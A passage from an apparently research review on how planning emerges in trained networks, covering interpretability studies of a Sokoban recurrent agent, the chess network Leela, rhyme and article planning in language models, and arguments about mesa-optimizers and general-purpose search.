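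The reverse edit would change what the network prefers without changing its predictions. A researcher who wanted it to favour long routes would find no length penalty to reverse. She could slow the spread of activation or give long routes a head start, as in the 13-step test, but either change would alter where the network expects boxes to go. Making it indifferent to turns would require changing the turn kernels, which also encode where a box goes after a turn.

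The target positions are an exception. The network receives them as part of the board, and several channels do little except mark them. Moving a target changes where the backward routes begin but doesn't change any kernel. The corridor network had the same limited separation.

Selection is easier to isolate. The researchers identified the inhibitory weights, and setting them to zero removed the competition but left both routes in place. The channels that pick out the next move are also distinct from those that hold the plan. But the separation is incomplete, because pruning and timing also help decide which route wins, before or during the competition. The turn kernels, like the inhibitory weights, connect channels for different directions, so setting a whole kernel to zero may remove some of the network's ability to plan turns as well.

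In DRC, then, prediction and evaluation are thoroughly entangled, while selection is partly separate. This refutes the separability premise as a general claim about planners. A defender of the irreducibility argument could still argue instead that the planner has two parts, a selection mechanism and an entangled predictor-evaluator, and ask how either could be useful without the other. That question can't be answered from the structure of the finished network.

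### How far the findings extend

The main analysis covers a single trained network, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted future moves. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, as well as forward and backward extension kernels. The paper reports the inhibitory pattern for "most" of the networks. Training this architecture on Sokoban evidently produces similar solutions each time.

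Other architectures may learn something else. DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its grids match the board, and each kernel applies the same rule at every square, so a small improvement to one extension kernel could improve routes all over the board. The network also reuses its layers and keeps unfinished work in memory. All of these features were built in before training. Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans in a Sokoban network without memory, and preliminary evidence in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they did not give a comparable account of either network's weights.

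Taufeeque and colleagues describe several gaps in the account of DRC. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and returns to the first, which saves walking, but they cannot explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Some of the network's choices therefore depend on unidentified heuristics, and a distinct evaluator could in principle be among them. The 21 uninterpreted channels are an obvious place to look, although the researchers describe them as not very useful to the network.

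### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, citing its planning process and its path activations, which they regard as a learned value function. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one reads the definition of a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. DRC holds several routes at once and keeps one, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective. The path activations reflect targets and obstacles, but also which route had a head start and which direction has the larger weights. They measure how strongly the network supports a route, and the 13-step test shows that this can differ from how good the route's outcome would be.

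The same research group was more cautious in 2024. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which means scoring several plans and choosing the best. They reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no scores for competing plans, and the number of idle steps the network needed for a level had little relation to the number of positions a standard search program had to examine. Later work weakens that conclusion, because it found competing routes and a mechanism that chooses between them. But it found no such scores, so DRC still falls short of explicit search. DRC does meet the looser definition that Bush and colleagues use, because it forms plans, revises them in response to predicted obstacles and acts on them.

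A generous definition can include even a simpler network. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the work that led to the Sokoban studies, describes a network that blocks off the dead ends of a maze until only the path between two points remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. DRC's range of goals is broader but still narrow. It can plan for targets anywhere on the board, and even for more boxes than it was trained on, but its goal in all of these experiments was to get boxes onto targets.

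## The order in which planning appears during training

We cannot tell from the finished Sokoban network whether its selection mechanism developed before, after or together with the entangled weights that predict and evaluate. Checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, are a better source because researchers can repeat the same measurement on each one. Two groups have done this with DRC networks. Others have followed networks as they learned to forage, find paths through graphs or switch between skills they already had.

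### When the directions began to compete

Taufeeque and colleagues examined checkpoints from across their network's two billion training steps. They looked at the weights between the short-term box channels, where winner-takes-all competition determines which way a box will go. At each checkpoint, they averaged the weights that connect a direction to itself and separately averaged the weights that connect different directions. Competition requires the first average to be positive and the second to be negative.

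Both averages stayed near zero for the first 10 million steps. Between 10 and 19 million, the first became positive and the second negative. The signs did not change again, but the magnitudes kept growing and reached about 0.5 and 0.2 by the end of training. So the pattern needed for competition was in place before 1 per cent of training was complete.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this a rapid phase transition, but the score they use makes it look more sudden than it may have been:

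score = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

Here "self" and "cross" are the two averages. If self is positive and cross is negative, the score is exactly +1, however small the averages are. Averages of 0.001 and −0.001 score the same as 0.5 and −0.2. If the signs are reversed, the score is −1. The score can therefore move from one extreme to the other when the two averages drift slowly through zero. The strengths are better evidence, and they grew throughout the remaining 99 per cent of training. This counts against the part of the separability premise that treats each component as either present or absent.

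According to the appendix that reports these measurements, the extension kernels, which encode where a pushed box goes, and the winner-takes-all kernels also emerge in distinct phases. The measurements do not establish this, because they are designed to track only selection, and the appendix does not report when the extension kernels emerge. The "self" average may also mix the two mechanisms. A kernel that continues a route to the right also connects "box-right" channels to each other, so an average over the whole kernel would include weights used for prediction. The channel labels apparently come from the finished network, so a channel that ends up tracking pushes to the right may have done something else at 5 million steps.

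In their 2024 study of the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how many more levels it solved when they gave it eight idle steps before its first move. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels it grew a little more until 200 million steps and then held steady, while on medium-difficulty levels it slowly shrank. The researchers speculate that the network developed better heuristics for when to think. If so, the smaller benefit does not mean that the network planned less. The benefit could have begun before or after 19 million steps, so we cannot determine from the two studies together whether selection came first.

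### Readable plans and time to think

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their own DRC agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each checkpoint because the probes predict what the agent will later do, which changes as it learns. They also tested each checkpoint on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many more it solved when given five idle steps at the start. The more accurately the probes read a checkpoint's plans, the more extra levels it solved. The correlation was strong and held for all three layers of the network.

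They then tested when the agent became able to improve a plan while standing still. Five idle steps give the network 15 rounds of computation, so they compared the accuracy of the arrows after the first round and after the fifteenth. This ability also appeared early in training, and checkpoints that refined their plans more tended to gain more from the extra time. After 50 million training steps, the plans were still somewhat harder to read than in the finished agent, so the map kept improving after the agent had begun to use it.

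These results again suggest that planning improves by degrees, contrary to the all-or-nothing part of the separability premise. An agent with a partly formed map seems to get part of the benefit. But a correlation across checkpoints is weak evidence that the map causes the benefit, because any two abilities that improve with training will be correlated. The fifty checkpoints also come from one training run, so they are not independent. The arrows may also become easier to read because a competent agent behaves more predictably.

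The best evidence that the agent acts on its arrows still comes from experiments in which Bush and colleagues rewrote the arrows in the fully trained agent. Repeating those experiments at early checkpoints would show when the arrows began to control the agent's moves, but not whether prediction came before evaluation, since an arrow combines the two.

### Foraging skills that arrive in stages

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agents had a recurrent memory but saw only a small area around themselves. They earned reward by keeping their health, food, water and energy above half, so they had to find food, remember where it was, avoid predators and sleep.

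Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel farther, balance food against water more strategically and make tools much more often. Their defence against predators then improved gradually. The agents did not learn all these skills together, and each skill is useful separately. But these are whole behaviours rather than parts of planning, and an agent may travel farther without planning because it has learned a simple rule for exploring. The abrupt changes are also weak evidence that the parts of planning arrived together, since an ability can develop for a long time before it affects performance.

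The researchers could also decode an agent's position from its memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, and the decoding became more accurate over training. This is closer to a world model, although the future positions of an agent that follows a fixed habit would also be predictable. Trained agents also seemed to evaluate places, since they preferred to return to patches where they had seen more food and met fewer predators, but the researchers did not report when in training this preference developed.

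However, these agents' training included an extra loss that rewarded them for predicting their own position. When the researchers removed it, the decoders did no better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones.

This gives the uselessness premise some support. Tracking position would have helped in large arenas, but the network did not learn to do it from the ordinary reward, at least not in a form that a linear decoder could read. It learned to do so when position tracking was rewarded separately. A defender of the irreducibility argument could fairly say that the designers got past the obstacle by rewarding one part on its own.

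### Single links first, lookahead later

Path-finding in a graph shows more clearly how one ability builds on another. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used star-shaped graphs, with several arms leading out from a centre. A network reads the centre, the end point of one arm and a list of the links, and has to write out the path from the centre to that end point.

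Suppose one arm runs from the centre through B and C to D, another runs through E and F to G, and the target is G. Nothing near the centre shows whether the first step should be B or E, so the network has to trace the links from G back through F to E before it can choose. Writing the path from G to the centre is much easier, because each point has only one link towards the centre.

An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, writes its answer from beginning to end, so it has to make the hard choice first. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and can fill in positions in any order. The diffusion models learned to start at the target and work backward. As the graphs grew, the autoregressive models needed far more training examples than the diffusion models. The difference disappeared when Trainin and colleagues had both kinds of model either write the path in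 reverse or name only the first step from the centre.

The diffusion models' accuracy rose in a single jump. The autoregressive models' accuracy jumped at the same point, plateaued for a long time and then jumped again. Trainin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model learned the single links at the first jump and that the autoregressive models then used them to learn lookahead along a whole arm, which they describe as a strict hierarchy. Making the models larger or smaller moved the jumps but did not merge them. Mamba, an autoregressive model with a different architecture, learned more smoothly.

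If this interpretation is right, the uselessness premise is false for this task. Knowledge of the single links is a simple world model, and it is useful before the network can look ahead. With two arms, an autoregressive model that knows the links but guesses the arm will get half of the paths right. A diffusion model can solve the whole task with the links alone, because it works backward and never reaches a junction where it would have options to evaluate or choose between.

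The second jump is harder to interpret. To choose the right arm, the network must trace each arm, check whether it ends at the target and act on the answer. These abilities may have developed one after another or together. The hierarchy is inferred from when accuracy rose, because the researchers studied the models' internal representations only after training.

As in ForageWorld, an extra training signal made a large difference. The autoregressive models learned far more easily when Trainin and colleagues also trained them to predict the description of the graph. This rewards a network for representing the graph's structure even before it can find a path. In both studies, the part closest to a world model developed more readily when a training signal other than the final task could improve it.

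### Thinking that needs something to switch to

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when training will favour actions that earn no reward and change only the agent's internal state. They call these actions thinking. In their model, the agent's choice depends on the situation s and a thought state τ. Each thought state therefore has its own sub-policy, or way of behaving, and thinking switches the agent from one sub-policy to another.

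They prove that an optimal policy never thinks, since thinking delays the reward and an optimal policy already contains the right action. Thinking can only help an agent that is still learning. Their analysis uses policy iteration, a method that calculates the value of the current policy exactly and then changes each choice to the best one available. It replaces an action with a thought only if

γ · V(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every action a

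where τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to. Say γ is 0.9 and the best action in the current thought state is worth 0.50. If the other sub-policy is worth 0.60, thinking is worth 0.54, and the agent learns to think. If the other sub-policy is worth 0.55, thinking is worth only 0.495, and it does not.

The gains-only premise holds exactly in this model. The uselessness premise holds in a limited form, because the ability to switch is useless unless there is a better sub-policy to switch to. But a sub-policy can earn reward without any switching, so training can build the sub-policies first and the switch afterwards.

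Hanna and Corrado tested this on a grid of 25 squares. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that wandered between two opposite corners, giving the signal "A" before it headed for one and "B" before it headed for the other. The new task was to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. The network soon learned to give the signal "A", walk to the first corner, give the signal "B" and walk to the second. A pretrained network that could not use the signals learned much more slowly. Networks without pretraining failed with or without the signals, but we can conclude little about thinking from this, because the reward was too rare for an untrained network to learn from.

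The experiment covers only selection among sub-policies. The agent learns which signals lead to reward, and it doesn't need to predict where a sub-policy will take it. A network that had learned several useful heuristics could learn to switch between them this way without having a world model.

### Planners that learn on a schedule

Designers who build a world model and an evaluator into an agent also have to deal with how the parts depend on each other. The agents in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) learn partly from outcomes that their world model simulates, which does not help while their value estimates are still poor. The designers therefore start by training the evaluator on real experience while holding the world model and the policy fixed. In *Second Thoughts* (2026), the agent's planner stays off for the first 20,000 steps so that the world model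 can learn. It switches on when the agent's returns have improved by less than 5 per cent over the previous 50,000 steps.

Such schedules work because a world model can learn from what actually happens next and an evaluator can learn from actual rewards, so the parts can learn separately even though they need one another to plan. This is a counterexample to the strong form of the uselessness premise, which holds that a part on its own lowers no error at all. However, it is a counterexample only because the designers gave each part its own error to lower.

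However, training the parts completely separately can hurt performance. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents that learned prediction and evaluation jointly with agents that spent their first million steps learning the world model, then froze it and learned values. The staged agents did worse, even with a million extra steps, probably because they had learned to represent each situation for prediction alone, which suited evaluation poorly. Prediction and evaluation can therefore benefit from shaping the same representation, even in a planner with distinct parts.

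### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured prediction, evaluation and selection separately while a network was learning to plan. Comparisons between language models of different sizes, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Where's the Plan?* (2026), cannot show the order in which these parts develop, because a large model is not a later stage in a small model's training.

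The Sokoban network would be a good subject, since researchers already know roughly what to look for. The competition between directions took shape before 20 million steps, so a researcher could save a checkpoint every 100,000 steps up to that point, which would give her 200. At each one she would identify the path channels afresh and test the three parts. She would then train new networks with one part blocked at a time:

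| Part | Test at each checkpoint | Way to block it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Activate one square of a route and check whether the activation spreads to where the box would go and stops at walls | Hold the weights that extend routes to neighbouring squares at zero |
| Evaluation | Offer two possible pushes, one of which traps the box, and compare the network's support for each | Train on levels without traps, so that the network has no reason to learn the difference |
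| Selection | Draw two complete routes, one slightly stronger, and check whether only one survives | Stop the weights between different directions from becoming negative |

The evaluation test uses two possible pushes because the network gives low activation to impossible pushes as well as bad ones. Evaluation is the hardest part to block because it shares weights with prediction in the finished network, and freezing those weights would block both.

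Training did produce this planner, so a premise of the irreducibility argument must be false here, and the experiment would show which one. If prediction developed first and improved the network's play before any competition appeared, the uselessness premise would be false. If prediction and evaluation developed together from the earliest checkpoints, the network may never have had one without the other, and the separability premise would be false of its history as well as its final structure. If the parts were distinct and nearly useless alone, but started small and grew together, as in the product of three factors, only the all-or-nothing claim would be false.

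The researcher has to block parts because the order in which they appear does not show whether one depends on another. If the extension kernels still developed and play still improved without competition, then prediction did not need selection to be useful. She would also need several random starts for each condition, and control runs that restrict a similar number of other weights, because a network may find a substitute for the part she blocks.

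Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, have used a similar method on transformers. They divided the training signal for an internal feature into three components. One comes from the feature's use in predicting the next symbol, one from its use in later predictions, and one from other positions in the sequence where the same weights are also useful. They could measure each component throughout training or block it.

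In one task, a network had to find which symbols most often followed the letter A. This takes two layers. The first records what came before each symbol, and the second uses that record. The record had no immediate use, and when the researchers blocked the gradient from its later use, the network never learned the task. When the gradient was left intact, the first layer learned to make the record because the second layer could use it. A part can therefore develop without being useful on its own, as long as the gradient from the parts that use it can reach it.

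They also studied OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and represents the board internally. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and the training signal from the next prediction did not clearly contribute to how the network represented them. The network learned to represent them anyway, mainly because the same weights were useful at other points in the game. This is direct evidence that shared weights can acquire an ability in one setting because they are useful in another, as the case for entangled planning requires. But OthelloGPT was trained on random games, and its training did not favor good moves, so the result shows how part of a world model can develop, not how a planner does.

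A researcher could adapt this method to the Sokoban network by letting activations pass forward through the competition between directions while blocking the gradients that flow back through it. This would take a modest amount of compute, because the network has only 1.29 million weights, and a hundred runs of 20 million steps would together take as many steps as the single run Taufeeque and colleagues have already completed.

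## Partial lookahead in chess networks and language models

If planning can develop gradually, some trained networks should have only part of it. They might represent a likely future move and use it to choose the present one, without comparing that future with others. Researchers have found lookahead of roughly this kind in a chess network and in several language models. But a represented future move is evidence only of a world model. Researchers need separate tests to show that a network also compares alternatives, and few have run them.

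### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, in which a neural network guides a hand-written tree search. The network learns to suggest moves by imitating the results of the search. Without the search, it chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for lookahead within that single pass. It uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, each with one winning line. Leela plays the first and third moves of the line, and the opponent plays the second.

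The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. A probe reading them identified the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15 per cent accurate on a copy of the network with random weights.

To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position, for example by removing a piece. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the calculation for the original one, a technique called activation patching. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to 37 per cent.

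One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and a single number controls how much it carries between them. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one to zero had an effect at least as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 per cent.

Another 78 heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square. This made Leela much less likely to choose the correct first move in 60 per cent of these puzzles. The heads apparently help Leela work out what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet, which is a function of a world model. They probably have simpler uses too, such as tracing what a knight attacks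 now. If so, they could have improved Leela's heuristics before they helped with lookahead, although nobody has checked which use came first.

### Whether Leela compares lines

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that ideally they would have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader. Their experiments do not distinguish between a network that evaluates several first moves by what could follow each and one that represents a single attractive checkmate and prepares for it.

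Jenner also described an informal test on a few positions where either of two first moves led to checkmate. The network's estimate of winning stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of these moves and fell when they interfered with both. A network that evaluates a position by its better line would behave this way, but the researchers never turned the test into a full experiment.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested alternatives more systematically, using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. So the network can represent two lines at once, and each affects how likely the network is to choose the move that leads to it.

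This result can arise without a learned comparison mechanism. Leela's designers built in an output layer that gives every legal move a score and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. If each score already reflects a predicted future, the output layer is enough to select a move.

Cruz also found signs of lookahead to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and the seventh seemed close to the network's limit. The mechanism is partly general, since the head that carries information back from the third move does the same for some later moves. But that head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and a different head is more active in other lines. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

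### When a heuristic overrules the lookahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final output. About 46 per cent of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

The lookahead still worked in these puzzles, which Leela had failed to solve. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved, and cutting the same attention link still made the correct move less likely. But 87 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted Leela's activations so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.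 Its learned preferences for safe play had evidently outweighed the lookahead.

Sandmann and colleagues then compared the position after each puzzle's correct move with the position after the move Leela chose. Leela's own value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of the puzzles, so a planner that looked one step ahead and used this output as its evaluator would almost always have preferred the correct move to Leela's. Leela therefore has a usable evaluator and some ability to predict, but in these positions it does not choose moves by evaluating the positions it predicts, and its lookahead is one of several influences on the move.

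### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rhyme is a convenient test of lookahead because the word that ends a line limits which words can come before it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. They had trained an auxiliary network to break the model's activations into features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

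The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed along with the ending, so the model had been using the planned word to build the line. When the researchers added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green", even though this broke the rhyme.

This is good evidence that the model predicts an ending, keeps at least two candidates open and writes towards one of them, but it is not evidence of a separate evaluator. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which makes a word's likelihood nearly the same thing as its suitability for the line, so a strong "rabbit" feature may indicate both.

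Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence is also limited to a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with the other. Adding this difference at a single token usually made the second line switch to the other rhyme. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

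Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal in language models, but their main intervention is weaker evidence than it looks. It worked in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line. A model that does no planning could show the same effect, because it could use the altered rhyme sound at that word when it generates the rhyme. At the line break, the intervention had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

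Another of their tests avoids this problem. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining text. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the wording must already have made that rhyme more likely. But the model need not have planned the whole line, since preparing the last few words would be enough.

### What a probe can miss

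A probe may find information in a network that does not affect the network's decisions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future outputs, but the model would not need to plan any of them.

The experiments in *Where's the Plan?* show how misleading a probe can be in practice. The researchers trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations at the line break. In three families of open models, the probes worked better on larger models, which might suggest that larger models plan more. The researchers then replaced the activations at one position with those from a first line that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme:

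| Model | New rhyme after replacing the last word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. In the others, that information may have accumulated there simply because the models attended to the nearby rhyming word. Five attention heads account for most of the transfer to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and replacing them has almost no effect unless all five are replaced together.

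The objection is much less damaging to the work on Leela, because Jenner and colleagues' patching and attention experiments do not depend on their probe. It does apply to part of Cruz's work, where probes could decode the opponent's future moves from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

Interventions can also mislead. Inserting a rhyme at the line break shows that the model responds to information there, but not that it normally relies on it. The best evidence comes from suppressing something the model produced itself and seeing its behaviour change as expected, as with "rabbit" and "habit".

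### How planning changes with size

The researchers who gave the counting example also studied the Qwen-3 family, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a".

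In the largest version, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed on these prompts, but they had similar features, and making those features five times stronger greatly improved their performance. These smaller versions seem to have forecast the right word, but too weakly to overcome their preference for "a". A partly developed planner would look like this, although these are separate, fully trained models.

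The same models did much less planning in couplets. The larger ones usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, they retrieved the sound they needed from the first. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the wording of the line changed, but the new wording did not make that rhyme easier to reach. The larger models showed signs of more local planning, sometimes preparing a short phrase such as "in the night".

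The researchers conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks that are common and matter most to the training error. Choosing between "a" and "an" fits this conclusion well. The model has to look only one word ahead, and doing so helps immediately because the article is the next word it has to predict.

### Alternatives in code and in graphs

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter test. They count a model as planning only if one of its features represents a later token and suppressing that feature early has three effects. It must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. They applied this test to Gemma-2-2B on 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. The model planned in 13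 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither label clearly. On the carrot prompt, it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of planning.

The base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it wrote the wrong formula for tetrahedral numbers. Features for the "2" in the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, were active, but so were features for a minus sign in the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

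The base version had therefore maintained two plans and followed the worse one. This is direct evidence that alternative plans compete, but it comes from a single case. The model may also have been recalling two partly memorized formulas instead of predicting where each would lead. Nainani and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning improved the choice between plans that the base version could already form.

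Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives across a whole dataset. They trained small language models to find paths through graphs, each with two correct paths and a decoy. They then measured how much the activations before the answer revealed about each path, using mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They considered only the problems that the model solved:

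| Length of path | Training | Information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | Next token | 7.60 times | 92% |
| 4 nodes | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 times | 88% |
| 6 nodes | Next token | 1.45 times | 60% |
| 6 nodes | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 times | 85% |

The models evidently distinguished the unused correct path from the decoy, and did so much more clearly when the paths were short. How far ahead they looked also depended on the task. When the same kind of model had to continue sentences from an artificial grammar, the information about its later decisions fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. In path-finding, the information did not decline steadily like this, and on short paths the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. This would make sense if the models worked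 backward from the goal.

Using mutual information avoids the risk that a trained probe, rather than the network, is doing the computation, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information it stores. The models may have marked both correct paths as leading to the goal and picked one without comparing them. Because the paths were equally good, the task didn't require a comparison.

### A step towards search or a substitute for it

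Partial lookahead can be useful by itself. Anticipating the word "accountant" helps a language model choose "an" over "a", and anticipating its next move helps the chess network Leela find its current one. Neither network has to generate several plans and score their outcomes to do this.

These networks already had a selection mechanism, since their output layers rank every legal move or possible token. A defender of the irreducibility argument could raise this as an objection, but the same is true of almost any network that chooses between outputs, so training such a network never has to build all three parts from nothing.

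It is less clear that partial lookahead leads to explicit search. In Leela, it looks more like a substitute for it. The network learned to approximate the results of a search in a single pass, and its lookahead fades after a few moves. Unlike the Sokoban network, it cannot run for longer on a hard position. When the network's first choice is wrong, the external tree search can usually correct it.

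A good substitute for search, like a good heuristic, may even delay the learning of search. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles where a heuristic overrode the lookahead. On average, the search assigned 93 per cent of its weight to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move. But they think the positions most likely never came up in training.

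The two futures in Cruz's puzzles and the two formulas in Gemma-2-2B are the best evidence for the other view. A network that represents more than one future already has some of what explicit search requires, and it could improve gradually by representing more futures or judging them more accurately. It is unknown whether any network has improved this way, because none of these studies measured how lookahead developed during training.

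## Whether a general planner can grow out of entangled heuristics

A defender of the irreducibility argument can accept all of this evidence and reply that the planners in it are narrow. The Sokoban network only puts boxes on targets, and Leela only plays chess. The planning that matters most is general planning, which works for goals that were absent from training. The delivery cart could serve a new goal because its operator replaced the evaluator without changing the world model. In an entangled planner, changing how the network evaluates outcomes also changes how it predicts them. Training might therefore produce narrow planners but never a general one.

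This reply succeeds only if general planning requires separate parts and a network that starts with entangled parts cannot develop separate ones. Two examples weaken the first claim. An agent that stores the successor representation can adapt to new rewards immediately, even though its predictions are entangled with its old policy. A network can also receive its goal as an input, as the Sokoban network receives the positions of the targets, so the goal can change without anyone replacing a component. But such a goal has to fit the format used in training, so the defender can still ask where a planner for a broad range of goals would come from.

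### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes the kind of planner the defender has in mind. General-purpose search takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, without having to list complete plans and score each one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store may start by looking for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. Each constraint rules out many plans that the person never has to consider.

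A search that accepts new goals can call itself to solve subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can use the same procedure to look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. Such a search is useful even if the overall goal never changes, because every subproblem has a new goal. This is a possible reason why training on a single task could produce a general search.

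Wentworth also argues that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. One way to generate them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the end point is a rough guide to which squares to explore first. This guide works for any start and end point.

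A network could learn these reusable heuristics one at a time and benefit from each, so general planning could develop gradually. Wentworth thinks a system's abilities might rise rapidly when it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many such heuristics. This sudden rise could follow long, gradual preparation.

### Whether search is worth its cost

Like Hubinger and colleagues, Wentworth expects training to favour search because search is more compact than a long list of responses. If search needs fewer weights, the remaining weights can vary without disrupting it. A larger share of all possible weight settings then implements search, so training is more likely to find one of them.

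Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that a short program can be very slow. An extreme example is a sorting program that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Programmers like short programs because they save them time, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation and gains nothing from leaving some of it unused. Vendrov imagines a network with 50 steps in sequence and 100 million multiplications in each, or 5 billion in total. If predicting and scoring one plan took 100 million multiplications, the network could examine only 50 plans and would have no computation left for anything else. Good heuristics might make better use of the same computation.

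Vendrov allows for exceptions such as randomized mazes, where there may be no shortcuts for heuristics to exploit, so search would add little overhead. The argument also covers only search, which Vendrov defines as evaluating many candidates and returning the best. Gradient descent might still favour other goal-directed procedures, such as a thermostat's, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference.

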